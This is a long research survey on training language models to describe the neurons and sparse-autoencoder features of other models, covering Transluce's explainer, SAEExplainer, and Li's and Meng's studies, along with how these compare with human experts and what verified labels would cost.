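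We can't work out from these scores how many puzzles GPT-4 solved, because almost any two neuron descriptions look similar on this scale. With the original prompt, GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's descriptions of randomly chosen GPT-2 neurons had a similarity of 0.82, even though most of those neurons have poor explanations. With the simpler prompt, the similarity for the 1,000 best-explained neurons was 0.90, which is higher than the 0.85 between GPT-3.5's descriptions and the human ones on the puzzles. The puzzles may be harder, but two models from one company may also write more like each other than like the people who wrote the answers.

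Nineteen examples are far too few for ordinary fine-tuning. Transluce found another use for them.

### How Transluce produced its training set

Choi and colleagues wanted to describe every neuron in the feed-forward layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so they needed an explainer that took little compute to run and a way to judge each description without asking a person.

To collect exemplars, the team ran a million chatbot conversations and a 10-billion-token sample of web pages through the subject model. They divided the text into three equal parts, one for writing descriptions, one for choosing among them and one for final tests. Neurons in this model can have negative as well as positive activations, so each neuron has two sets of exemplars and needs two descriptions. For example, one neuron has strongly positive activations on "eastern" and "east coast" and strongly negative activations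 on places in the Pacific Northwest, such as Puget Sound.

GPT-4o-mini, not yet fine-tuned, wrote 50 descriptions for each set of exemplars. Each prompt contained a different selection of exemplars and one of the 19 neuron puzzles, chosen at random, with its answer. This variation made the descriptions differ, which matters because the next step keeps only the best.

To rank the drafts, the team needed a simulator that could run millions of times. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to take a description and a passage and output a whole number from 0 to 10 for each token. For example, given the description "phrases indicating due dates or deadlines" and the text "Submissions are due September 1st", it was trained to predict the real neuron's activation on each token, rescaled to that range.

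Ideally, the descriptions in this training set would be accurate, but Choi and colleagues note that accurate descriptions are expensive to obtain by hand. They therefore trained two simulators in succession. The first learned from 2,109 neurons, each paired with random drafts, good or bad. It could still learn from these because even a rough description helps predict a neuron's activations. The first simulator then ranked drafts for 2,000 new neurons, and the team trained a second simulator on the top-ranked drafts. These were better than the descriptions used to train the first, although no person had chosen them.

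For 2,000 randomly chosen neurons, the team kept the highest-scoring of the 50 drafts on each side and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to produce that draft directly from the exemplars. This is distillation, which means training one model on the selected or improved output of another. The prompts in this training set no longer included a puzzle. The fine-tuned model then wrote 25 descriptions for each side of every neuron, and those the simulator scored highest became Transluce's public database.

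The team also fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the database entries for 8,000 neurons. It scored slightly higher than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini that had written the descriptions in those entries.

| Descriptions | Who wrote them | How they were checked |
|---|---|---|
| 19 puzzle answers, used in the first prompts | OpenAI researchers | Correct by construction |
| Training set of the first simulator | GPT-4o-mini | Unchecked |
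| Training set of the second simulator | GPT-4o-mini | Ranked by the first simulator |
| Training set of the first explainer (2,000 neurons) | GPT-4o-mini | Ranked by simulator |
| Public database, and training set of the second explainer (8,000 neurons) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini | Ranked by the second simulator |
| Test set (100 neurons) | One human expert | Tested on the simulator and revised by the expert |

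People also wrote the instructions and decided how to score, but no person wrote or approved the individual descriptions that either explainer learned to produce. The puzzles may still have influenced the style of those descriptions. Each first draft came from a prompt that included one human-written answer, and GPT-4o-mini may have copied that answer's length or phrasing. If so, that style passed into the training set.

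The machine-written drafts were selected by how well they predicted real activations on text that GPT-4o-mini had not seen when writing them, a test that MILAN's human captions never went through. The simulator's ranking adds information that GPT-4o-mini did not have when it wrote them, because the ranking depends on the subject model's behaviour. This probably explains how an explainer could improve by training on its own output. The original GPT-4o-mini would need about 150 samples per neuron to match the average best score that the fine-tuned version achieved with 50.

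### The comparison with a human expert

To see how good the descriptions were, Choi and colleagues first had four experts describe several neurons each. The expert whose descriptions consistently scored highest, a member of the research team, then described 100 more neurons, randomly sampled from all layers. For each neuron, the expert described either the positive or the negative side.

The expert received the same pool of exemplars as the explainer, didn't see the machine-written descriptions, and tried an average of three drafts per neuron on the simulator. The fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 drafts per neuron. For each, the draft that scored highest on the selection text was then evaluated on the test text.

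| Simulator | Machine-written | Human-written | Neurons where the machine scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B | 0.61 | 0.55 | 75 of 100 |
| Prompted Llama-3.1-70B | 0.38 | 0.34 | 65 of 100 |

Both differences in average score are statistically significant, the first overwhelmingly ($p = 4 \times 10^{-9}$) and the second less so ($p = 0.02$).

This comparison is between two procedures, one giving the explainer 25 attempts and the other giving the expert three. Using separate test text removes any benefit from drafts that happened to suit the selection text, but more attempts still make finding a good description more likely. The expert, unlike the explainer, could revise a draft in response to its score. *NeuronScope* (2026), which describes neurons with a team of prompted agents, criticises sampling like Transluce's for lacking this feedback. Choosing the best of four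 annotators also helped the human side.

Descriptions that most readers would consider equivalent can differ in score by 0.06. For the neuron that responds to reinforcement learning, the explainer's description, "Technical terms related to reinforcement learning" followed by three examples, scored 0.83. The expert's description also named terms related to reinforcement learning, but its examples included "efficiency", "training" and "outcome measures", and it scored 0.74. Those examples probably led the simulator to predict activity on ordinary uses of words like "training".

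### Could the simulator favour machine-written text?

Before it scored any human description, the simulator had learned from thousands of descriptions by GPT-4o-mini. A fine-tuned simulator learns what a phrase usually implies about activations in its training data, which may differ from what the phrase means to a reader. For example, GPT-4o-mini might often write "mentions of stability" for neurons that are actually active on the letters "stab". The simulator could then learn to predict activity on "stab" in "stabbed" whenever it receives that phrase, and the description would score well even though it would mislead readers. If the expert used the same phrase in its ordinary sense, for a neuron that does respond to the idea of stability, the simulator would make worse predictions.

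That example is invented, but Choi and colleagues acknowledge the general risk that a fine-tuned simulator will learn patterns that people can't interpret. More ordinary differences in style could have the same effect. GPT-4o-mini tends to write compact noun phrases, often followed by a few quoted tokens. People who left explanations on Neuronpedia often wrote more loosely. One user said that a neuron "seems to fire most strongly on measurements" but also on colours such as red and black. A simulator trained on few such hedged, two-part sentences has had little practice predicting activations from them.

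Selection can magnify any such advantage. The fine-tuned simulator chose the drafts that the explainer trained on, and then chose the best of 25 drafts for every neuron. If two drafts would be equally useful to a person but one uses wording that the simulator handles better, the simulator picks that one, and the explainer learns to write that way. The expert could also adapt to the simulator, but only over three drafts and without prior training on its choices.

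Choi and colleagues address this concern in the second row of the table. There, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct used a prompt in the style of Bills and colleagues, without any fine-tuning on neuron descriptions. The explainer stayed ahead even though it couldn't benefit from a style familiar from the fine-tuning data.

Replacing the fine-tuned simulator lowered both the explainer's scores and the human scores by about 38%, so the explainer's relative lead barely changed, from 11% to 12%. If the fine-tuned simulator had given machine-written text a large bonus, the explainer's scores should have fallen more than the human scores. The scores are rounded averages, and a weaker simulator doesn't have to lower all correlations in proportion, so a small bonus is still possible. But style in the fine-tuning data probably doesn't account for most of the lead.

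The second score leaves other possibilities open. Llama-3.1-70B is itself a language model, so it may work better from another language model's text than from a person's notes. Changing the simulator also doesn't fix the leniency towards broad descriptions that EleutherAI criticised. Transluce met this problem when it used the database. Its interface showed "bible" neurons on text unrelated to the Bible, and pilot experiments led the team to call for a score that rewards precision.

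The natural test of readability would be to have people predict activations from both kinds of description. Atkinson and Feucht report that Bills and colleagues ran a related check in 2023, that people preferred the explanations with higher scores. Transluce's evidence is more indirect. The explainer tended to score well on the same neurons as the expert, so the two at least tended to do worse on the same neurons. Choi and colleagues suggest training a future simulator on the activations that people would predict from a description, which would bring human judgement into the part of the pipeline that scores descriptions.

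On the available evidence, the explainer probably did at least as well as this expert at predicting strong activations, which is reason to question the assumption that human descriptions must make better training data for neurons. The result is weaker evidence on whether people would find the explainer's descriptions as useful as the expert's, or on descriptions that require reasoning beyond the exemplars.

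### Why more human examples lowered the scores

Choi and colleagues varied the number of puzzles in the prompt of the original GPT-4o-mini and scored its descriptions of 1,000 neurons. Prompts with one puzzle gave better results than prompts with more, however many drafts the team sampled. This seems to count against human examples, but it may not settle the matter.

Choi and colleagues attribute this to extra examples making the drafts more alike. If 50 drafts all follow the same pattern, choosing the best gains little over taking any one. Asking the model to reason step by step before answering also lowered scores, and they suspect the same cause. But one puzzle was better even when GPT-4o-mini wrote a single draft, where diversity can't matter. They say their explanation doesn't cover this case.

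There are at least two other possible causes. The puzzles have clean, deliberately interesting rules, and a model given several of them may produce similar rules for real neurons, many of which are messy. The scoring may instead be responsible, because the fine-tuned simulator was trained on drafts from prompts with exactly one puzzle, and text from other prompts was less like its training data. Choi and colleagues raised this objection to their own comparison of activation formats and repeated that comparison with a prompted simulator. It seems to apply to the number of puzzles as well.

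The experiment tested examples in a prompt, which repeated material from the same 19 artificial neurons. Fine-tuning on human descriptions changes the model's parameters and can draw on thousands of different neurons, so the result gives little reason to expect that human-written training data would do harm.

### What it cost

Describing every neuron cost $15,951 for GPT-4o-mini and $5,174 for 2,891 GPU hours of simulation, or about 4.6 cents per neuron. This covered writing and scoring 25 drafts for each of a neuron's two sides. Most of the expense was in showing the model its evidence. The project used about 51 billion input tokens and 0.6 billion output tokens, or roughly 2,200 prompt tokens for each 26-token description.

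The expert couldn't have described the whole network, but the explainer's first training set needed only 4,000 descriptions. At 3.6 minutes each, the expert could have written them in 240 hours, or about six working weeks, so replacing the machine-written targets would have been laborious but possible. Transluce's published comparisons don't include an explainer trained on human-written descriptions, so we can't measure how much human targets would have helped or hurt.

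### Learning from activations in place of people

No explainer of 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained on human-written descriptions of a language model's parts. Li et al. and Meng et al. both used machine-written labels. SAEExplainer, by He et al., also starts with machine-written labels but then learns from the subject model's activations.

After ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4o-mini's labels, the explainer writes several candidate descriptions for each feature in a new set. Another language model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers run those texts through the subject model. A candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on any of its texts. If none of the texts activate the feature strongly, or if the candidates' scores are too close together, the researchers drop the feature.

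They pair a better description with a worse one for the remaining features. The better one, $y_w$, is the highest-scoring candidate, and the worse one, $y_l$, is usually the best of those that score clearly lower. For example, if four candidates score 120, 110, 60 and 0, and "clearly lower" means at least 30% lower, the pair consists of the candidates that scored 120 and 60. The candidate at 110 is too close to the top score, and the one at 0 is likely to be so wrong that rejecting it would teach the explainer little.

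Training uses direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that compares the explainer's current probabilities $\pi_\theta$ with those of a frozen copy from the start of the round, $\pi_{ref}$. For a feature with input $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

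Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the explainer close to the frozen copy. At the start, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss falls to about 0.626 if training doubles the probability of the better description and halves that of the worse one. The subject model's activations determine which description becomes more probable, unlike in plain cross-entropy training.

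He and colleagues ran two rounds, and the improved explainer from the first wrote the candidates for the second. They compared the result with descriptions from Neuronpedia. The table gives generative accuracy, which measures how reliably a language model can use a description to write text that activates the feature. The figures are percentages for the first of the two layers tested in each model.

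| Subject model | GPT-4o-mini labels | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | SAEExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 21.0 | 38.9 | 40.0 | 46.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.9 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 58.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 37.6 | 35.3 | 44.4 | 53.6 |

SAEExplainer first learned from GPT-4o-mini's labels, and its later descriptions scored well above them. That measure is close to what the training rewarded, so some of the gain was to be expected. The steering test is more independent, because SAEExplainer never trained on a feature's effects on output. Its steering score rose from 62.7 to 71.0 on Gemma-2-9B, from 69.3 to 76.0 on Llama-3.1-8B, and by less on Gemma-2-27B, from 64.0 to 67.7. In the other layer of Gemma-2-27B, it scored 38.3, only slightly above the one-in-three rate expected from guessing, and GPT-5's descriptions scored 40.0.

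One weakness of the training score is that a long description naming many specific things can get a high score even if only one of them is right, because a single strongly activating text is enough. The successful description of the Dart feature, for example, mentions the language, its core library, a particular file, a class and two programming concepts. It is hard to tell from one high activation which of these the feature responds to, but a person could find out by testing them one at a time.

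Some recent systems use activations as feedback without any training. In *SAGE* (2025), an agent proposes several explanations of an SAE feature, tests them on the subject model and refines them over several turns. It can keep more than one explanation if the feature responds to more than one pattern. *NeuronScope* also revises descriptions based on the activations they produce. Transluce's expert did much the same by hand. In a similar experiment by Bills and colleagues, GPT-4 proposed counterexamples and then revised its explanation based on the neuron's response.

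*Neurons to Words*, by Puglisi, Valdés and Metzger, comes nearest to training a language model on human annotations of activations, but the network it explains is a small vision model that recognises handwritten digits. The researchers inspected the filters of the network's first layer and found that they responded to lines, corners, curves and textures. They then chose seven shapes, generated 15,000 synthetic images, and captioned them automatically with the number of shapes in each. They also captioned 100 images of real digits by hand in the same format, for example "Image with 3 shapes: 1 corner, 1 horizontal, 1 diagonal".

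For each image, the researchers encoded the layer's 1,568 activations as a string of letters representing five levels, from zero to very high. They then fine-tuned two open models, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B, to produce the image's caption from this string. Humans wrote less than 1% of the captions, and those describe the shapes in one image, not what a given filter does. The researchers used their findings about the filters themselves, which are closer to human-verified descriptions, only to decide which shapes to count in the captions.

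## How many verified descriptions exist, and how many does training need?

People have verified descriptions of more than 20,000 neurons in vision networks, but of very few parts of language models. Of the 16 studies of language models that Feldhus and Kopf list, people wrote the descriptions in only two, and language models wrote them in the other 14. One of the two is Kevin Wang and colleagues' account of the GPT-2 Small circuit that identifies the indirect object of a sentence. In the other, from 2025, Marks and colleagues traced circuits made of SAE features, such as one that detects gender bias, and labelled the features by hand.

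The table also includes smaller sets that people wrote or approved for other purposes.

| Source | Parts described | Number | Who wrote the descriptions | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILANNOTATIONS | Neurons in seven vision networks | 20,272 | Mechanical Turk workers | Written from exemplars only |
| Neuron puzzles | Artificial neurons | 19 | OpenAI researchers | Correct by construction |
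| Choi and colleagues | Neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100 | One expert | Tested on held-out text |
| Meng and colleagues | SAE features of Gemma 3 27B | 23 | A language model, with the researchers' approval | Compared with exemplars |
| Wang and colleagues | Groups of attention heads in GPT-2 Small | 7 | The researchers | Tested by intervention |
| Marks and colleagues | SAE features in circuits of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 | No total in the survey | The researchers | Hand-labelled during circuit analysis |

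Vision neurons make up over 99% of the parts counted in the table. The counted parts of real language models come to 130.

Other human-written descriptions exist, but they are in different formats and cover different models. OpenAI's contractors explained some GPT-2 neurons in 2023, and Feldhus and Kopf mention a 2025 project whose annotators gave single neurons several labels each. In 2019, Voita and colleagues sorted the attention heads of a translation model into groups, such as heads that attend to adjacent words and heads that attend to rare ones. Volunteers leave comments on Neuronpedia, though one of them, "this neuron is a polysemantic mess", is no use as a training example. In November 2025, Feldhus and Kopf were still calling for a benchmark of components with agreed "gold" descriptions.

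They suggest two reasons why human evaluation is uncommon in this field. Saying what a component does is difficult and costly, and the answer is ambiguous if the component responds to several unrelated things. Researchers have also mostly produced explanations for experts who debug models, so they have had less reason to ask what an ordinary reader would understand.

### Li and colleagues' explainer and the copying baseline

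For language models, estimates of how many descriptions an explainer needs have to come from machine-written labels. Li and colleagues provide the most detailed figures, using Llama-3.1-8B as the subject model and SAEs with about 131,000 features per layer. The labels came from Neuronpedia, and nobody checked them before training. Neuronpedia had no features for one of the model's 32 layers, so the data cover the other 31. The team set aside 50 features from each of those layers for testing, or 1,550 in total.

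An LM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, rated how well each of the explainer's descriptions matched the Neuronpedia label on a five-point scale, which the team converted to scores from 0 to 100. The judge is fairly lenient. Its instructions give "mentions of jazz musicians and concerts" and "references to music" as an example of a match that earns the second-highest rating, worth 75 points. To validate the judge, one person chose which output in each of 100 pairs better matched its label. The person and the judge made the same choice 64 times and opposite choices three times. In the other 33 cases, one of them picked an output and the other rated the two equal.

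A high judge score could simply mean that the SAE has many similar features and that the explainer has memorised their labels. To test this, Li and colleagues built a baseline that does nothing but copy. For a new feature with direction $v$, it finds the training feature $v_i$ with the largest inner product and outputs that feature's label $D(v_i)$:

$$E_{NN}(v) = D\left(\arg\max_{v_i \in S_{train}} \langle v_i, v \rangle\right)$$

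Suppose the training set has only two features, "city names" with direction $(1, 0)$ and "river names" with direction $(0, 1)$. A new feature with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ has inner products of 0.6 and 0.8 with them, so the baseline outputs "river names". If the new feature is active on the names of river ports, the baseline can't output that label, because no training feature has it.

The table compares this baseline with trained explainers and with an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The untrained model received each vector at five strengths, and the researchers kept its best answer. All columns except the judge's are simulation scores multiplied by 100.

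| Explainer | Judge, SAE features | Simulation, SAE features | Simulation, full activations | Simulation, activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Copying the nearest feature | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Neuronpedia's own labels | 100 | 43.3 | – | – |

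Copying achieves more than three quarters of the trained explainer's judge score, so the evidence that the explainer learned a skill is its 17.7-point lead over copying. The trained Llama explainer also beats copying on full activations and activation differences (the last two columns), which is further evidence because it trained only on SAE features. A full activation is the subject model's whole internal state at one token. An activation difference is the change in that state between two similar prompts, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of".

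Copied labels also match the reference labels much better than the untrained model's answers do, but they predict activations less well. So a model can produce plausible labels in Neuronpedia's style without describing the feature accurately.

These results vary with the subject model. When Li and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma-2-9B, the judge scores were 43.5 for its own trained copy, 57.1 for the instruction-tuned version, and about 33 for copying.

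### What 1,024 examples per layer achieve

Li and colleagues then trained on smaller samples. The smallest they report in detail has 1,024 features per layer, or 31,744 examples over 31 layers, which is 0.8% of the training data. (An appendix gives 32,000 features per layer and 131,000 in total, but the 0.8% figure implies 131,000 per layer.) The table shows what percentage of its final score each method reached with this sample. The approximate scores in the last column are the Llama explainer's percentages multiplied by its final scores.

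| Measure | Copying | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, approximate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, SAE features | 55% | 35% | 71% | 54 |
| Simulation, SAE features | 56% | 24% | 80% | 36 |
| Simulation, full activations | 55% | 46% | 89% | 44 |
| Simulation, activation differences | 75% | 66% | 81% | 26 |

The Llama explainer does about as well with under 1% of the labels as copying does with all of them, so Li and colleagues call it about a hundred times more data-efficient. With that fraction of the labels, it does somewhat worse than copying on the judge's measure and better on the other three.

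The percentages make the small sample look better than it is, because they are measured from zero instead of from the untrained model's score. The untrained model's judge score was 40.1, and training on the small sample provides about 14 of the 36 points between that and the final score, or two fifths. On the simulation score for SAE features, the small sample provides no gain, since the explainer trained on it and the untrained model both score about 36. The comparison favors the untrained model, which gets five attempts with the best one counted, while the trained explainer gets one. Still, about 32,000 labels seem to teach the explainer much of what Neuronpedia's labels look like and rather less about predicting activations.

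How many labels an explainer needs also depends on how similar it is to the subject model. Qwen3-8B is about the same size as the subject, Llama-3.1-8B, but gains much less from the small sample than Llama-3.1-8B does. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain its own internals more accurately than another model can. When trained on all the data, however, two close relatives of the subject, Llama-3-8B and the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, had judge scores of about 77, no worse than Llama-3.1-8B itself.

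An explainer can partly adjust to another model's activations without labels. For the larger Llama-3.1-70B, the team first trained a linear map on ordinary web text to convert the subject's activations into the explainer's. This raised the judge score from 63.9 to 74.1. Labels can then be used to teach the explainer to describe features.

It isn't clear whether 1,024 examples would be enough for an explainer that covers a single layer. Removing the layer number from the prompt, or replacing it with a wrong one, left about three quarters of the output tokens unchanged. For Llama, copying also worked better when the search covered every layer. Features in different layers are therefore probably similar enough for labels from one layer to help with the others, and the relevant number of examples may be closer to 32,000 than to 1,000.

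### Filtered labels for a single layer

Meng and colleagues give a more direct answer because they trained a separate explainer for each layer. They also checked the quality of the labels before using them, by picking 200 random features from layer 31 of Google's Gemma 3 27B and reading the top examples by hand. For 155 features, the examples had no coherent pattern. For the other 45, the Neuronpedia label was accurate for 23 and inaccurate for 22. So only 11.5% of the sample had both a clear pattern and a correct label.

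The language model Qwen3-30B filtered the labels for training in two stages. It received up to 12 text examples per feature, each a short window around the token with the strongest activation. It checked whether the label covered that token in each example, and rated from 1 to 5 how consistent the pattern was and how specific the label was. To pass the first stage, a label needed ratings of at least 3 and a match on three quarters of the examples. The second stage used up to eight examples and required ratings of at least 4 and seven matches out of eight. A stricter "gold" standard, used only for test features, required both ratings to be 5.

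The filter seems to have been about as strict as the researchers were. Layer 31 has about 262,000 features, but after the team set aside 2,200 passing labels for testing, fewer than 24,000 remained for training. The pass rate was therefore below about 10%, close to the 11.5% that the researchers accepted by hand. They also read 50 of the passing labels and found them generally consistent with the examples.

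The same Qwen model then judged whether the explainer's description agreed with the filtered label, answering yes or no. It was told to answer yes even if one concept was a subset of the other or the two were strongly associated. The figures below are the percentages of yes answers for layer 16 of Gemma 3 27B. The general set contains 1,000 features that met the training standard, and the strict set contains 1,000 that met the gold standard. The low-index set contains 200 gold-standard features near the start of the SAE's list, where the SAE's training method puts the features that matter most for reconstructing activations.

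| Training examples | General set | Strict set | Low-index set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| 1,500 | 36.4 | 41.3 | 74.0 |
| 3,000 | 38.4 | 40.7 | 76.0 |
| 6,000 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 76.0 |
| 12,000 | 48.1 | 49.2 | 80.5 |
| 24,000 | 51.0 | 50.6 | 78.5 |
| 48,000 | 52.3 | 56.1 | 80.5 |

Training on the first 1,500 examples brings the explainer to about 70% of its final score on the general set, 74% on the strict set and 92% on the low-index set. After that, each doubling of the data adds about three points on the general and strict sets. Gains on the low-index set are harder to judge because two points there correspond to four features. Meng and colleagues trained each explainer only once, so small differences between rows may be due to chance.

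Part of that early jump probably comes from the model just learning the task. The untrained model scores almost zero, presumably because it can't interpret a vector inserted into its prompt. A few hundred examples might be enough to teach it to do that, but Meng and colleagues didn't test fewer than 1,500.

Extra labels helped much less in the last layers. At layer 53 of the 27B model, doubling the labels from 12,000 to 24,000 raised agreement on the general set only from 24.5% to 26.7%. In a late layer of the much smaller Gemma 3 1B, going from 12,000 to 48,000 raised agreement from 3.9% to 5.5%. Meng and colleagues note that inserting the vector late leaves fewer layers to interpret it, though each layer also has a different SAE with different features. Better labels won't solve the problem if it comes from having too few layers left.

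However, labels for one SAE or model can also help describe features in others. The layer-16 explainer agreed with the labels for 64.4% of the general test features from a smaller SAE for the same layer, which it had never trained on. With a linear map trained on unlabelled text, it also described features of the 1B model slightly better than an explainer trained on 24,000 of that model's own labels, with 18.2% agreement against 17.6%. For the 4B model it did worse, with 32.8% against 37.6%. A research group could therefore carefully verify one set of labels in one model and get some use from it in others.

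### What would human checking buy?

Li and colleagues had a person examine 100 of their explainer's outputs that the judge had scored zero. Poor Neuronpedia labels caused 43.5% of these zero scores, and mistakes by the judge caused 11%. In another 18%, the feature was active too rarely to provide enough examples for a description. Only about 27% were plain errors by the explainer.

One of these features is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label for it mentioned technical terms for "computational or algorithmic processes". The explainer described it as phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts, which is much closer, but scored zero.

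The audit doesn't provide an error rate for the labels in general. A zero score means the explainer's description and the label disagreed completely, so bad labels are probably more common in this sample than elsewhere. The sample also leaves out cases where the explainer repeated the label's mistake, because the judge would have rewarded them. Meng and colleagues' random sample avoids both problems, but it comes from a different model and SAE.

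An explainer can learn the right description from labels that are often wrong if the errors are scattered. Cross-entropy training moves the explainer's probabilities toward the frequencies of the labels it sees. Suppose there are 100 city-name features that the explainer can't tell apart, and 50 are labeled "city names" while each of the others has a different wrong label. The explainer will learn a probability of about 0.5 for "city names" and 0.01 for each wrong label, so its most probable output is correct. But it will also learn errors that follow a pattern. If 60 of the features are labeled "words about travel", it will learn to output that instead.

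In Li and colleagues' results, the trained explainer's simulation score was 45.1, slightly higher than the labels' 43.3, which is consistent with some errors cancelling out. But the gap is small, and the simulator was trained on Neuronpedia labels, so descriptions with their typical phrasing may score higher.

If this account is right, correcting training labels one by one would help less than the error rate suggests, and annotators should look first for mistakes that recur. For instance, a language model that reads top-activating examples might often name the topic of a passage when the feature responds to the passage's grammar. Checking a small sample would reveal this error, and a person could then rewrite the affected labels or change the prompt that produced them.

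Having humans check the test set has a clearer benefit, because errors there don't cancel out. Every wrong test label either penalises a correct description or rewards an incorrect one. Suppose that 10% of an explainer's test outputs score zero, and that the audit's proportions apply. Bad labels and judge errors would then account for the zero scores on 5.45% of all outputs, and fixing them could add up to 5.45 points to the average score. For comparison, the trained explainer's lead over copying was 17.7 points.

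Human annotators would also fail on some features. If a feature is almost never active, or its top examples have nothing in common, a human has the same poor evidence as a language model. But a human can at least write "no clear pattern", which would probably be better than a confident label.

### The budget for features

The table applies the pace of Choi and colleagues' expert, 3.6 minutes per description, to several possible projects. It also assumes that approving or rejecting an existing label takes one minute.

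| Task | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe Meng and colleagues' smallest training set | 1,500 | 3.6 | 90 |
| Describe Li and colleagues' test set | 1,550 | 3.6 | 93 |
| Check labels for Li and colleagues' small training set | 31,744 | 1 (assumed) | 529 |
| Describe that training set from scratch | 31,744 | 3.6 | 1,905 |
| Describe Meng and colleagues' largest training set | 48,000 | 3.6 | 2,880 |
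| Describe every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B | 458,752 | 3.6 | 27,525 |

At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, the 31,744 descriptions would cost about $95,000 and take one person roughly a year. The test set would cost less than $5,000. Describing every neuron would cost about $1.4 million if each description covered only the neuron's positive or negative side, as the expert's did. Describing both sides would take about 55,000 hours.

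These estimates leave out the time needed to find features worth describing. If only 22.5% have a coherent pattern, as in Meng and colleagues' sample, an annotator would have to look at about 141,000 features to find 31,744 that do. At one minute each, that would take 2,350 hours, more than writing the descriptions. It would make sense to have a language model first discard features with no apparent pattern and have people check the rest. Feature annotators might also work faster than Choi and colleagues' expert, who had to describe neurons that often respond to several things.

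Hiring cheaper workers is another possibility. The captions for MILAN cost just under $5,000 in wages, so a crowdsourced project of this size has been feasible for years. However, reading a dozen text fragments takes longer than looking at 15 pictures. Oikarinen (2026) also warns in *Beyond Top Activations* that Mechanical Turk workers are not experts and often make labelling errors.

Good statistical methods can compensate for some of those errors. Oikarinen estimates in *Rethinking Crowdsourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* that a crowdsourced test of vision-neuron descriptions costs $800, compared with $45,000 for equally accurate results by simpler methods. The savings come from choosing the most informative images for people to rate, then combining their answers with a prior estimate from SigLIP, an image-and-text model. A similar approach might work for text features, with a language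 model providing the prior estimate.

Machines can describe far more features than people can. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At 3.6 minutes each, people would need 90,000 hours. But an explainer needs only enough verified examples to learn from, and a determined research group could afford those. Verified feature descriptions are scarce mainly because nobody has paid for them, which may reflect doubts about the benefit, since the descriptions by Choi and colleagues' expert scored below the machine-written ones. Spending $95,000 on training labels would be hard to justify before someone has spent $5,000 on a verified test set that could show whether the labels help.

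### Circuits

Paying annotators helps less with circuits, because they have nothing to read until someone has done the research. A person can describe a feature by looking at a page of examples that software collected, but to describe an attention head's role, researchers first have to choose a task, find the heads that matter for it and intervene on them. Kevin Wang and colleagues' circuit, one of the best-studied, provides seven descriptions, one for each group of heads. At that rate, it would take about 214 such circuits to match the 1,500 examples in Meng and colleagues' smallest training set.

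The real requirement could be higher or lower. Descriptions from the same circuit overlap because one group's role makes sense only in relation to the others, so an explainer would probably learn less from seven of them than from seven unrelated ones. The evidence for circuits also varies more than the evidence for SAE features. Every SAE feature is a vector of the same length from the same kind of dictionary, but circuits differ in their tasks, components and supporting experiments. But an explainer might need fewer examples if it started from a model already trained on the research literature. There is no learning curve for role descriptions, so we can't say which effect is larger.

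Automatic methods produce some descriptions of attention heads. According to Feldhus and Kopf, Elhelo and Geva (2025) infer from a head's parameters how strongly it implements a known relation, such as that between a country and its capital, and had people rate how plausible machine-written descriptions were. These descriptions cover what a head does by itself, but its role in a circuit also depends on which other components it works with.

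Individual interventions are much easier to collect. In another experiment, Li and colleagues patched activations from prompts such as "Rome is the capital of" into a subject model's run on "Paris is the capital of" and recorded whether the answer changed and, if so, to what. They trained explainers to predict the result in words. The experiment determined the correct answer, so nobody had to write or check these examples. When Qwen3-8B was both subject and explainer, it got both parts of the answer right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a trained Llama-3.1-8B and 5.0% for an untrained Qwen.

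Much of this success didn't depend on the inserted activation. When the researchers trained Qwen without it, accuracy fell only to 59.9%, so the explainer could usually work out the answer from the prompt and the position of the change. Each intervention also replaced the state across a block of eight or nine layers, which is too coarse to isolate a single head. Finer experiments could supply thousands of true statements of the form "replacing this head's output changes the answer to Italy". Someone would still have to infer from many such results that the head copies names, and check that earlier heads determine which name it copies.

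## How reliable are published expert accounts of circuits?

Researchers have traced only a few circuits head by head. One of them is the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified 26 attention heads in this circuit and described the roles of seven groups of them. Later work on the same model, such as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), still uses these roles as a reference point.

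### The indirect-object circuit, traced backwards

The prompts came from 15 sentence templates filled with random names, places and objects. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores to probabilities, and the logit difference here is the right name's score minus the wrong name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John".

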